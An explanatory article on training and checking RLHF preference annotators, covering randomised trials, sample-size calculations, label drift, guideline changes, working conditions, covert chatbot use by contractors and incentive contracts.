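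The usual test of a reward model can miss a bias that annotators share, because a model that has learned the bias will score well if the same annotators labelled the test data. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, demonstrated this with simulated data for which they knew the correct labels. When simulated annotators made random errors, the trained classifier was better than its test score suggested. When the annotators overused one label, the classifier could be worse than its score suggested, even with a kappa of 0.8, which many researchers treat as a guarantee of quality.

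Reidsma and Carletta advise looking for patterns in the disagreements. One of their checks is whether two annotators' labels correlate on the items they disagree about. This does not work for a choice between two responses, because whenever Ana picks A, Ben must have picked B. The team can instead count how often Ana chose the longer response when they disagreed. If she did so on 20 of their 25 disagreements, length is probably influencing at least one of them. But this count can't detect a habit they share, so the team needs outside labels for that.

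### Designing a fair test

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the course with the effects of practice, easier pairs and revised guidelines. A randomised trial can separate them:

1. Recruit everyone first and give them the same guidelines. Then assign each person at random to the course or to a control group. If people could volunteer for the course, the most motivated annotators might take it and do better whatever it taught.
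2. Give the control group the same amount of paid time. They can reread the guidelines and label practice pairs, but without worked dilemmas, discussion or feedback.
3. Test both groups on pairs that neither has seen. Choose them as carefully as gold items and worked dilemmas, so that the designers agree on every label and a preference for length can't raise anyone's score.
4. Show each pair in one order to half of each group and in the other order to the rest. Otherwise, a habit of choosing the first response could look like an effect of the course. Count how often each group chooses the first response, because the course may have changed that habit too.
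5. Repeat some pairs in a later session, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, to measure test-retest consistency.
6. Choose accuracy as the main measure before looking at any results. Speed and confidence are poor substitutes, as the study by Markiewicz and colleagues showed.
7. Follow up everyone who was assigned to a group, including those who leave the course. If weaker annotators drop out of a demanding course, the remaining ones will look well trained.

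If the control group doesn't receive the guidelines, the trial measures the combined effect of the guidelines and the course. A team that already has good guidelines usually wants to know what the course adds, and for that both groups need the guidelines.

### How many labels the test needs

Suppose the control group is likely to label 70% of pairs correctly, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 78%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the number of labels per group is

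n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.08² ≈ 470

This formula treats the labels as independent, but labels from one person tend to resemble each other. A careful annotator, for example, will be right more often than average on most kinds of pair. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators made 2,520 choices about pairs of stories, and in 12 of 18 analyses the results varied more between annotators than between story pairs.

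If each annotator labels m pairs and the correlation between one person's labels is r, the team has to multiply the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 labels per person and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs about 910 labels from 46 annotators. With a correlation of 0.20, each group would need about 2,240 labels from 112 annotators. The team should estimate the correlation in its pilot instead of assuming that it is small.

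Collecting more labels from the same annotators soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs at least 24 annotators per group, however many pairs each one labels. A company with ten new annotators can't run the trial all at once, but it can randomise each new intake and combine the results over a year.

The test pairs also need variety. If everyone labels the same 20 pairs, one unusual pair can affect the result, and the trial gives little evidence about how people will label the thousands of pairs that follow. The team could instead draw each person's 20 pairs at random from a pool of 200. Each pair would then get four or five labels from each group on average.

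The analysis must account for which annotator gave each label. *JudgmentBench* does this by repeatedly resampling annotators, each with all their labels, instead of individual labels. It reports that experts' comparisons agreed 66.2% of the time, with a plausible range of 61.8–70.7%. The same method can give a range for the difference in accuracy between a trained group and a control group. A result of "8 points, with a range of 2 to 14" is more useful than "statistically significant", because the team can compare the lower end with the cost of the course.

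### Trained and untrained annotators compared

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared two groups on 209 preference pairs in areas such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group was highly educated staff who had gone through several rounds of annotation training, and the other came from the general public. Each group said which response was better or called the pair a tie.

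The groups gave the same label to 70% of pairs and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group labelled a tie and the other picked a winner. Leaving out ties raised the share of matching labels to 77%. Most disagreements were therefore about whether a gap in quality was big enough to count, and a clear definition of a tie might have reduced them.

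This comparison can't show that training caused the differences, because the trained group was also better educated and worked for the company. It also doesn't show which group was more accurate. The researchers had GPT-4 label 85 of the pairs, favouring those where the groups differed. It agreed with the trained staff on 64% and with the public on 44%. This hints that the trained staff were more accurate, but GPT-4 has its own biases and may share some of the trained staff's.

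*Style Over Substance* (2023) compared experts with crowdworkers, who differed in background rather than training. The experts were good at spotting factual errors, though they missed some. The crowdworkers' accuracy judgements gave short, correct answers an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a rating of 955. With an eight-point lead, the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. When judging helpfulness, the experts had a stronger preference for longer answers than the crowdworkers did. Expertise can evidently help annotators judge one quality without removing a possible bias in how they judge another.

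*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) had three annotators judge each example, including questions about images. After the researchers improved the instructions, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. There was no control group, and the figures measure agreement, so the annotators may have come to agree more often without becoming more accurate.

The strongest evidence comes from the randomised trial by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in which people compared routes through a simple game. The table shows how often their labels followed the rule taught to the trained group, and whether reward models trained on those labels produced good play more often.

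| Rule and game | Untrained | Trained | Reward models from trained labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count points, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Judge decisions, same game | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Count points, new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Judge decisions, new game | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |

The smaller gain, from 68.8% to 75.4%, is uncertain because each group had only ten people. If labels from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the roughly 490 labels in each group would carry about as much information as 140 independent ones. The smaller gain could then easily be due to chance, though the rise from 53.7% to 75.5% would still be clear. The control group had no labelling practice, so the trial does not separate the effect of learning a rule from the effect of practising. The results apply only to people who passed the checks of attention and understanding, because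 participants who failed were replaced.

### From better labels to a better model

Labels that follow a rule more closely do not always lead to a better reward model, as happened with the points rule in the original game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace part of the problem to the dataset, which had too few pairs in which one route reached the destination early and the other kept going. Without such pairs, a reward model based only on points can't learn how much finishing is worth. When they added 50 of them with calculated labels, the reward models improved. A labelling team can have the same problem if its annotators are accurate but never see, for example, a harmful white lie.

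The researchers compared the reward models by looking at graphs and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Chance could therefore explain why training in judging decisions led to better play in the new game without changing how closely people followed the rule.

Evidence from chatbots is harder to interpret because projects usually change several things at once. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially on every benchmark when their training data was well structured, verified and based on clear labelling protocols. People and language models shared the work of checking the data, so the improvement can't be credited to annotator training.

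Some labelling errors may also harm the reward model more than others. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preferences made the reward model significantly worse, and reversing their labels improved it. The labels on those pairs were probably wrong more often than right. A course that improves labels only on easy pairs could raise average accuracy and leave the most damaging errors in place.

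A team can test the full process, from annotator training to reward model, by having trained and untrained annotators label the same large set of pairs. It then trains a reward model on each group's labels, using the same settings and several random starts, and tests both models on labels from designers who took no part. Testing on either group's labels would favour the reward model that had learned that group's habits.

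The difference between the reward models may be small even if the course worked. Raising label accuracy from 70% to 78% helps about as much as doubling the data, and in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the dataset that benefited most from doubling gained an average of only 2.4–4.7%, depending on the model. Detecting a gain of that size could take thousands of test pairs. Most teams should therefore measure label accuracy first, and pay for the reward-model comparison only if the course has clearly improved it.

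## Keeping labels consistent during months of work

Annotators may label for months after passing a qualification test, and their judgement can drift from what the course taught them. The trained physical therapists had slipped slightly after one month. When the Estonian annotators rescored a set of mostly disputed texts after four months, their new scores matched their earlier ones only loosely.

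### Telling drift from ordinary inconsistency

Drift is a gradual change in one direction, and a consistency score alone doesn't reveal it. Suppose an annotator relabels 100 old pairs and changes 12 choices. If six changes favour the longer response and six the shorter, the annotator is just inconsistent. If ten favour the longer response, the annotator is probably giving length more weight than before, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

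A whole team can drift together, for example by copying one another's shortcuts, while agreement between annotators stays high. Gold items can reveal this drift, but one person's monthly score is too noisy to show much. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75% takes roughly 250 gold labels from before the fall and 250 from after. Twenty-five annotators who each label ten gold items a month would produce 250 labels a month, which is about enough to judge the team.

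Annotators eventually recognise gold items or mention them to colleagues. The team can replace some each month and keep the rest so that monthly scores remain comparable.

### When guidelines change and old labels stay

Google's raters say their guidelines changed while they were working. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of the contractor GlobalLogic for a Guardian article, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One worker, who chose between two responses, said the rules changed too fast to enforce consistently. Another said that Google's model could never use a racial slur until February 2025, when a new rule let it repeat one that the user had written. Raters would therefore have marked the same response as a violation in January and as acceptable in March.

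Google replied that its policies on hate speech had not changed. It also said that ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, inconsistent ratings would distort Google's measurements but not affect its training data. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

In RLHF, old labels can cancel out a new rule. Imagine that a company at first tells annotators to put the user's request first, and they prefer the response that writes the lie in 80% of pairs where the lie would cost someone money. The company then adds an exception for such lies, and the figure falls to 10%. If the dataset contains 600 labels from before the change and 400 from after it, the share for the lie is

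(600 × 0.80 + 400 × 0.10) / 1,000 = 52%

The reward model would still score the lie slightly higher than the refusal, by 0.08. Trained on the new labels alone, it would score the lie 2.20 lower. Adding labels until even 20% favoured the lie would take 3,600 new ones in total, so relabelling the 600 old pairs is far less work.

To find those 600 pairs, the team has to store the guideline version with every label. It also has to update the gold items, or the quality checks will penalise annotators who follow the new rule.

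### Time pressure and working conditions

A Google rater told the Guardian that she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more, and that her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. Reading two such responses takes about four minutes, so if a task contains two, the shorter limit would leave about 11 minutes for checking and rating instead of about 26.

Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, had less than a week of training. Her managers first told her to put quality before quantity, then asked why a task had taken an hour, and after two months told her to "just get the numbers done". In December 2024, Google also stopped letting contractors skip prompts outside their expertise, and told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. A course can teach annotators to recognise what they can't judge, but under a rule like this they can't skip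 it.

A survey of American data workers suggests that such problems are common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), published by the Communications Workers of America, the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15.

- 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they did not have adequate training.
- Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work.
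- 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, while only 30% of respondents said they received pay for such time.

The union also lists unpaid training time and unclear evaluation metrics among workers' problems. Annotators have little reason to study a worked dilemma carefully if they aren't paid for the time, and they can't correct their mistakes if nobody explains how the company scores their work.

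Irregular work adds to annotators' fatigue. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a worker called Katya whose first project for Mercor stopped two days after she started. Her next offer, to evaluate chatbot conversations, came on a Sunday evening, and the onboarding call was 45 minutes after she signed. Having just lost one job without warning, she worked until she had to sleep. Almost Social (2026) quotes a magazine report in which workers who didn't know how long their tasks would last swapped tips for staying awake.

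None of these accounts measured the effect on labels. People with complaints may be more willing to talk to a union or a journalist, and the survey covered many kinds of data work. The accounts are still a good reason to check whether accuracy on gold items falls late in a session or after a deadline is tightened.

### The rater state hypothesis

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that strain could push many annotators' choices in the same direction, which would do more damage than the random mistakes tired annotators might make. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, with a framework for testing it, and does not measure the effect in real labels. Most of its evidence about strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers, who see a lot of violent and abusive material.

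People under sustained strain may start to prefer responses that give immediate sympathy, validate the user unconditionally and put off practical advice. An annotator who has spent the week on prompts about suicide might choose a response that gives a daughter four sentences of sympathy over one that tells her what to say to her father. The strain could come from the preference pairs or carry over from moderation work for the same vendor.

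In the paper's example, annotators make 20% of the labels under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the more sympathetic response by 15 percentage points. Across all labels, the average shift is 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. If annotators would otherwise split evenly, they choose the sympathetic response 53% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.12 higher than the alternative. If the penalty for drifting from the chatbot's starting point has a weight of 0.1, reinforcement learning can multiply the odds of a sympathetic response by e^(0.12/0.1) ≈ 3.3, which raises the chatbot's rate of sympathetic responses from 50% to 77%.

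Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the shift and might not make it much easier to detect. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators, so the 48 is only an illustration.

A company could audit its own records to see whether annotators' preferences shift with session length, breaks and recent exposure to distressing material. It can get the first two from timestamps and the third from the prompts. The auditor would need to allow for changes in topic, model version and guidelines. If preferences then stayed stable across these conditions, that would be evidence against such an effect.

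Outsiders rarely have such records, so they would have to examine finished models. If the hypothesis is right, extra sympathy will appear mainly in answers about distress, loneliness or loss, and hardly at all in answers to neutral questions. Even if a model fits this pattern, its developer may have made it that way on purpose, as the paper acknowledges.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. A company could randomly assign annotators to label a distressing batch this week or next, and give everyone the same ordinary pairs in between. If the first group chose the more sympathetic responses in those pairs more often, exposure would be the likely cause. Limiting how long anyone works on distressing prompts is sensible whatever the result.

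### Annotators who secretly use chatbots

In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a 404 Media investigation, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what each user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. In a follow-up, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reports that multiple contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using a chatbot to do such work. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

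Internal documents forbid contractors from using AI. They also tell reviewers not to use AI detectors, which they call unreliable, and not to tell suspected contractors what gave them away. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit AI use and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

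New Scientist had reported similar behaviour in July. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian summary of that investigation, reports that many paid trainers use chatbots against company rules. A forum post by Infrapink quotes two more workers. "Alice" says only the sloppiest users get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. "Bob" secretly used AI at the training platform Outlier, then was promoted to a job that included checking random screenshots of workers' desktops to catch others doing the same.

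When an annotator copies a chatbot's choice, the course has no effect on the label. The annotator may understand exactly why a lie about a birthday card is worse than a lie about the shops, but the label records what another model preferred, probably without the company's guidelines. The usual quality checks can even improve. Suppose every annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, so two of them agree on 68% of pairs. If half of them start using the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, average agreement rises to

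0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 68% = 76%

If half of the team starts using the same chatbot to choose labels, accuracy may not change, but those annotators will make identical mistakes, which a reward model can learn. Checks that use repeated items or easy gold items may miss the problem, because a chatbot tends to repeat its own choices and do well on easy items.

Estimates of how often workers submit AI-assisted work vary widely. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It linked the ChatGPT histories of workers on a research platform to 712,930 submissions. AI help appeared in only 1% of submissions, although 68% of the observed workers had used it at least once. 5% of workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions, and they nearly always got paid, even when a study prohibited AI. Half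 of the assisted submissions involved choosing between fixed options, as preference labelling does, and the platform's AI detector did not cover such answers.

These workers took part in short research studies and had agreed to share their histories. Someone who labels similar pairs all day has more reason to automate the work, and may use a chatbot other than ChatGPT. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that crowdworkers often use language models, which can make their output more alike. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a more reassuring study by the recruitment platform Prolific. But it also quotes a political scientist who points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test its detection tool.

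To help spot annotators who copy labels from chatbots, a team can include gold items on which popular chatbots, when not given the guidelines, disagree with the designers. An annotator who keeps making the chatbots' mistakes may be copying them, or may just share their habits. Asking the annotator to explain a few recent labels on a short call is a fairer test than judging by punctuation. Mistaken accusations harm workers. Business Insider (2026) reports that the contracting company Handshake withheld pay from people it accused of breaking platform rules and told one of them that no appeal was possible. Handshake declined to comment on the pay issues, and OpenAI did not respond.

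Another contractor Cox interviewed, who had worked on models for various companies, ignored the responses and chose at random, or deliberately picked the worst one. Detection would not have stopped this person. Gold items can catch both habits, but only if the annotator doesn't recognise them.

### Showing annotators AI suggestions openly

Some teams give annotators AI suggestions to check. Even when this is done openly, it can change the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators identified themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or the influence of family, in quotations from community discussions. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw a language model's suggested themes as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the answer form.

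The suggestions did not save time. In the main dataset, annotators without help took an average of 54 seconds per quotation, while those with GPT-4 suggestions took between 66 and 79. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but failed the comprehension checks about as often as everyone else.

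When annotators in a study by Schroeder and colleagues saw a model's answers first, their labels moved significantly towards the model's. When the researchers used these assisted labels to grade language models, the models' measured performance rose. A team that creates gold items this way could therefore overestimate how well an AI judge matches human opinion.

The quotations had no single correct set of themes, so the experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. Preference labelling is also a different task, but an annotator torn between the comforting lie and the candid answer could easily accept a suggestion just because it came first. It is safest to have annotators record their own choice before they see any AI comment, and to save both the first and final labels. The AI can then point out a doubtful fact without recommending either response.

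### Checks and pay

No single remedy deals with all of these problems.

| Remedy | What it can find or fix | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs | Random choices; one person's drift | Fixed habits; a chatbot that gives the same answer twice |
| Gold items | Drift by the whole team | Errors on contested pairs; chatbot use, if the items are easy |
| Norming sessions | Different readings of a guideline | Drift shared by everyone present |
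| Versioned guidelines | Old labels that break a new rule | Annotators who never read the new version |
| Pay tied to quality | Low effort | Confusion; lack of knowledge; impossible deadlines |

Norming sessions can also do harm. The Google rater who compared pairs said that in consensus meetings "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Having raters label privately before and after the discussion reduces that risk. A designer can also bring one or two pairs from the first month, with their original labels, to show the group whether its standard has changed.

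Repeated pairs are most useful where careful people disagree. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and labels the rest at random. They compare two ways of estimating how often the annotator is careful. One checks the labels against an expert's, and the other checks whether the annotator labels the same pair the same way again.

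Suppose careful people split 60 to 40 on a certain kind of pair. A careful annotator will agree with a careful expert 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and an annotator who flips a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. Telling the two annotators apart reliably would take nearly 5,000 expert checks. If the careful annotator makes the same choice 90% of the time when shown a pair again, about a dozen repeated pairs would be enough.

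The advantage disappears on clear pairs. If careful people split 95 to 5 on a pair, the careful annotator and the expert agree about 90% of the time, so expert checks work just as well. Expert checks are also essential when annotators are supposed to apply the designers' judgement.

The same paper analyses how to base pay on these checks. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone who reaches a pass mark, while a linear contract pays a little more for every checked label that passes. Liu and colleagues compare each with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful every annotator is. Under a linear contract, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checked labels, so going from 25 checks to 100 divides it by 4. Under a binary contract, as with the gold-item bonuses, the same increase divides it by only about 2.4. No other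 type of contract reduces the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one, but these rates don't show which contract is better with only a few checks.

This example shows why the linear contract keeps annotators trying. Suppose a team checks 40 of an annotator's labels and pays either £40 if at least 32 are correct or, under the linear contract, £1 for each correct label. The table shows how much more the annotator earns on average by becoming more accurate.

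| Improvement in accuracy | £40 bonus | £1 per correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 80% | About £12 | £2 |
| 90% to 95% | About 60p | £2 |

The fixed bonus strongly motivates people near the pass mark but hardly motivates those well above it. A linear bonus rewards every improvement equally, and one unlucky label costs an annotator £1 instead of £40.

Either contract can reward the wrong behaviour if the check is poor. An annotator who always picks the longer response would earn the full bonus if it were based only on consistency across repeated pairs. Where annotators are supposed to give their own views, a bonus for matching an expert would reward them for hiding any disagreement.

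The analysis is also theoretical, and it treats careless labelling as a choice that money can change. An annotator who has 11 minutes to do 26 minutes of checking can't earn the bonus honestly, however large it is. Before setting any bonus, the team should time several trained annotators checking a sample of pairs properly, and base the deadline on the slower annotators' times.
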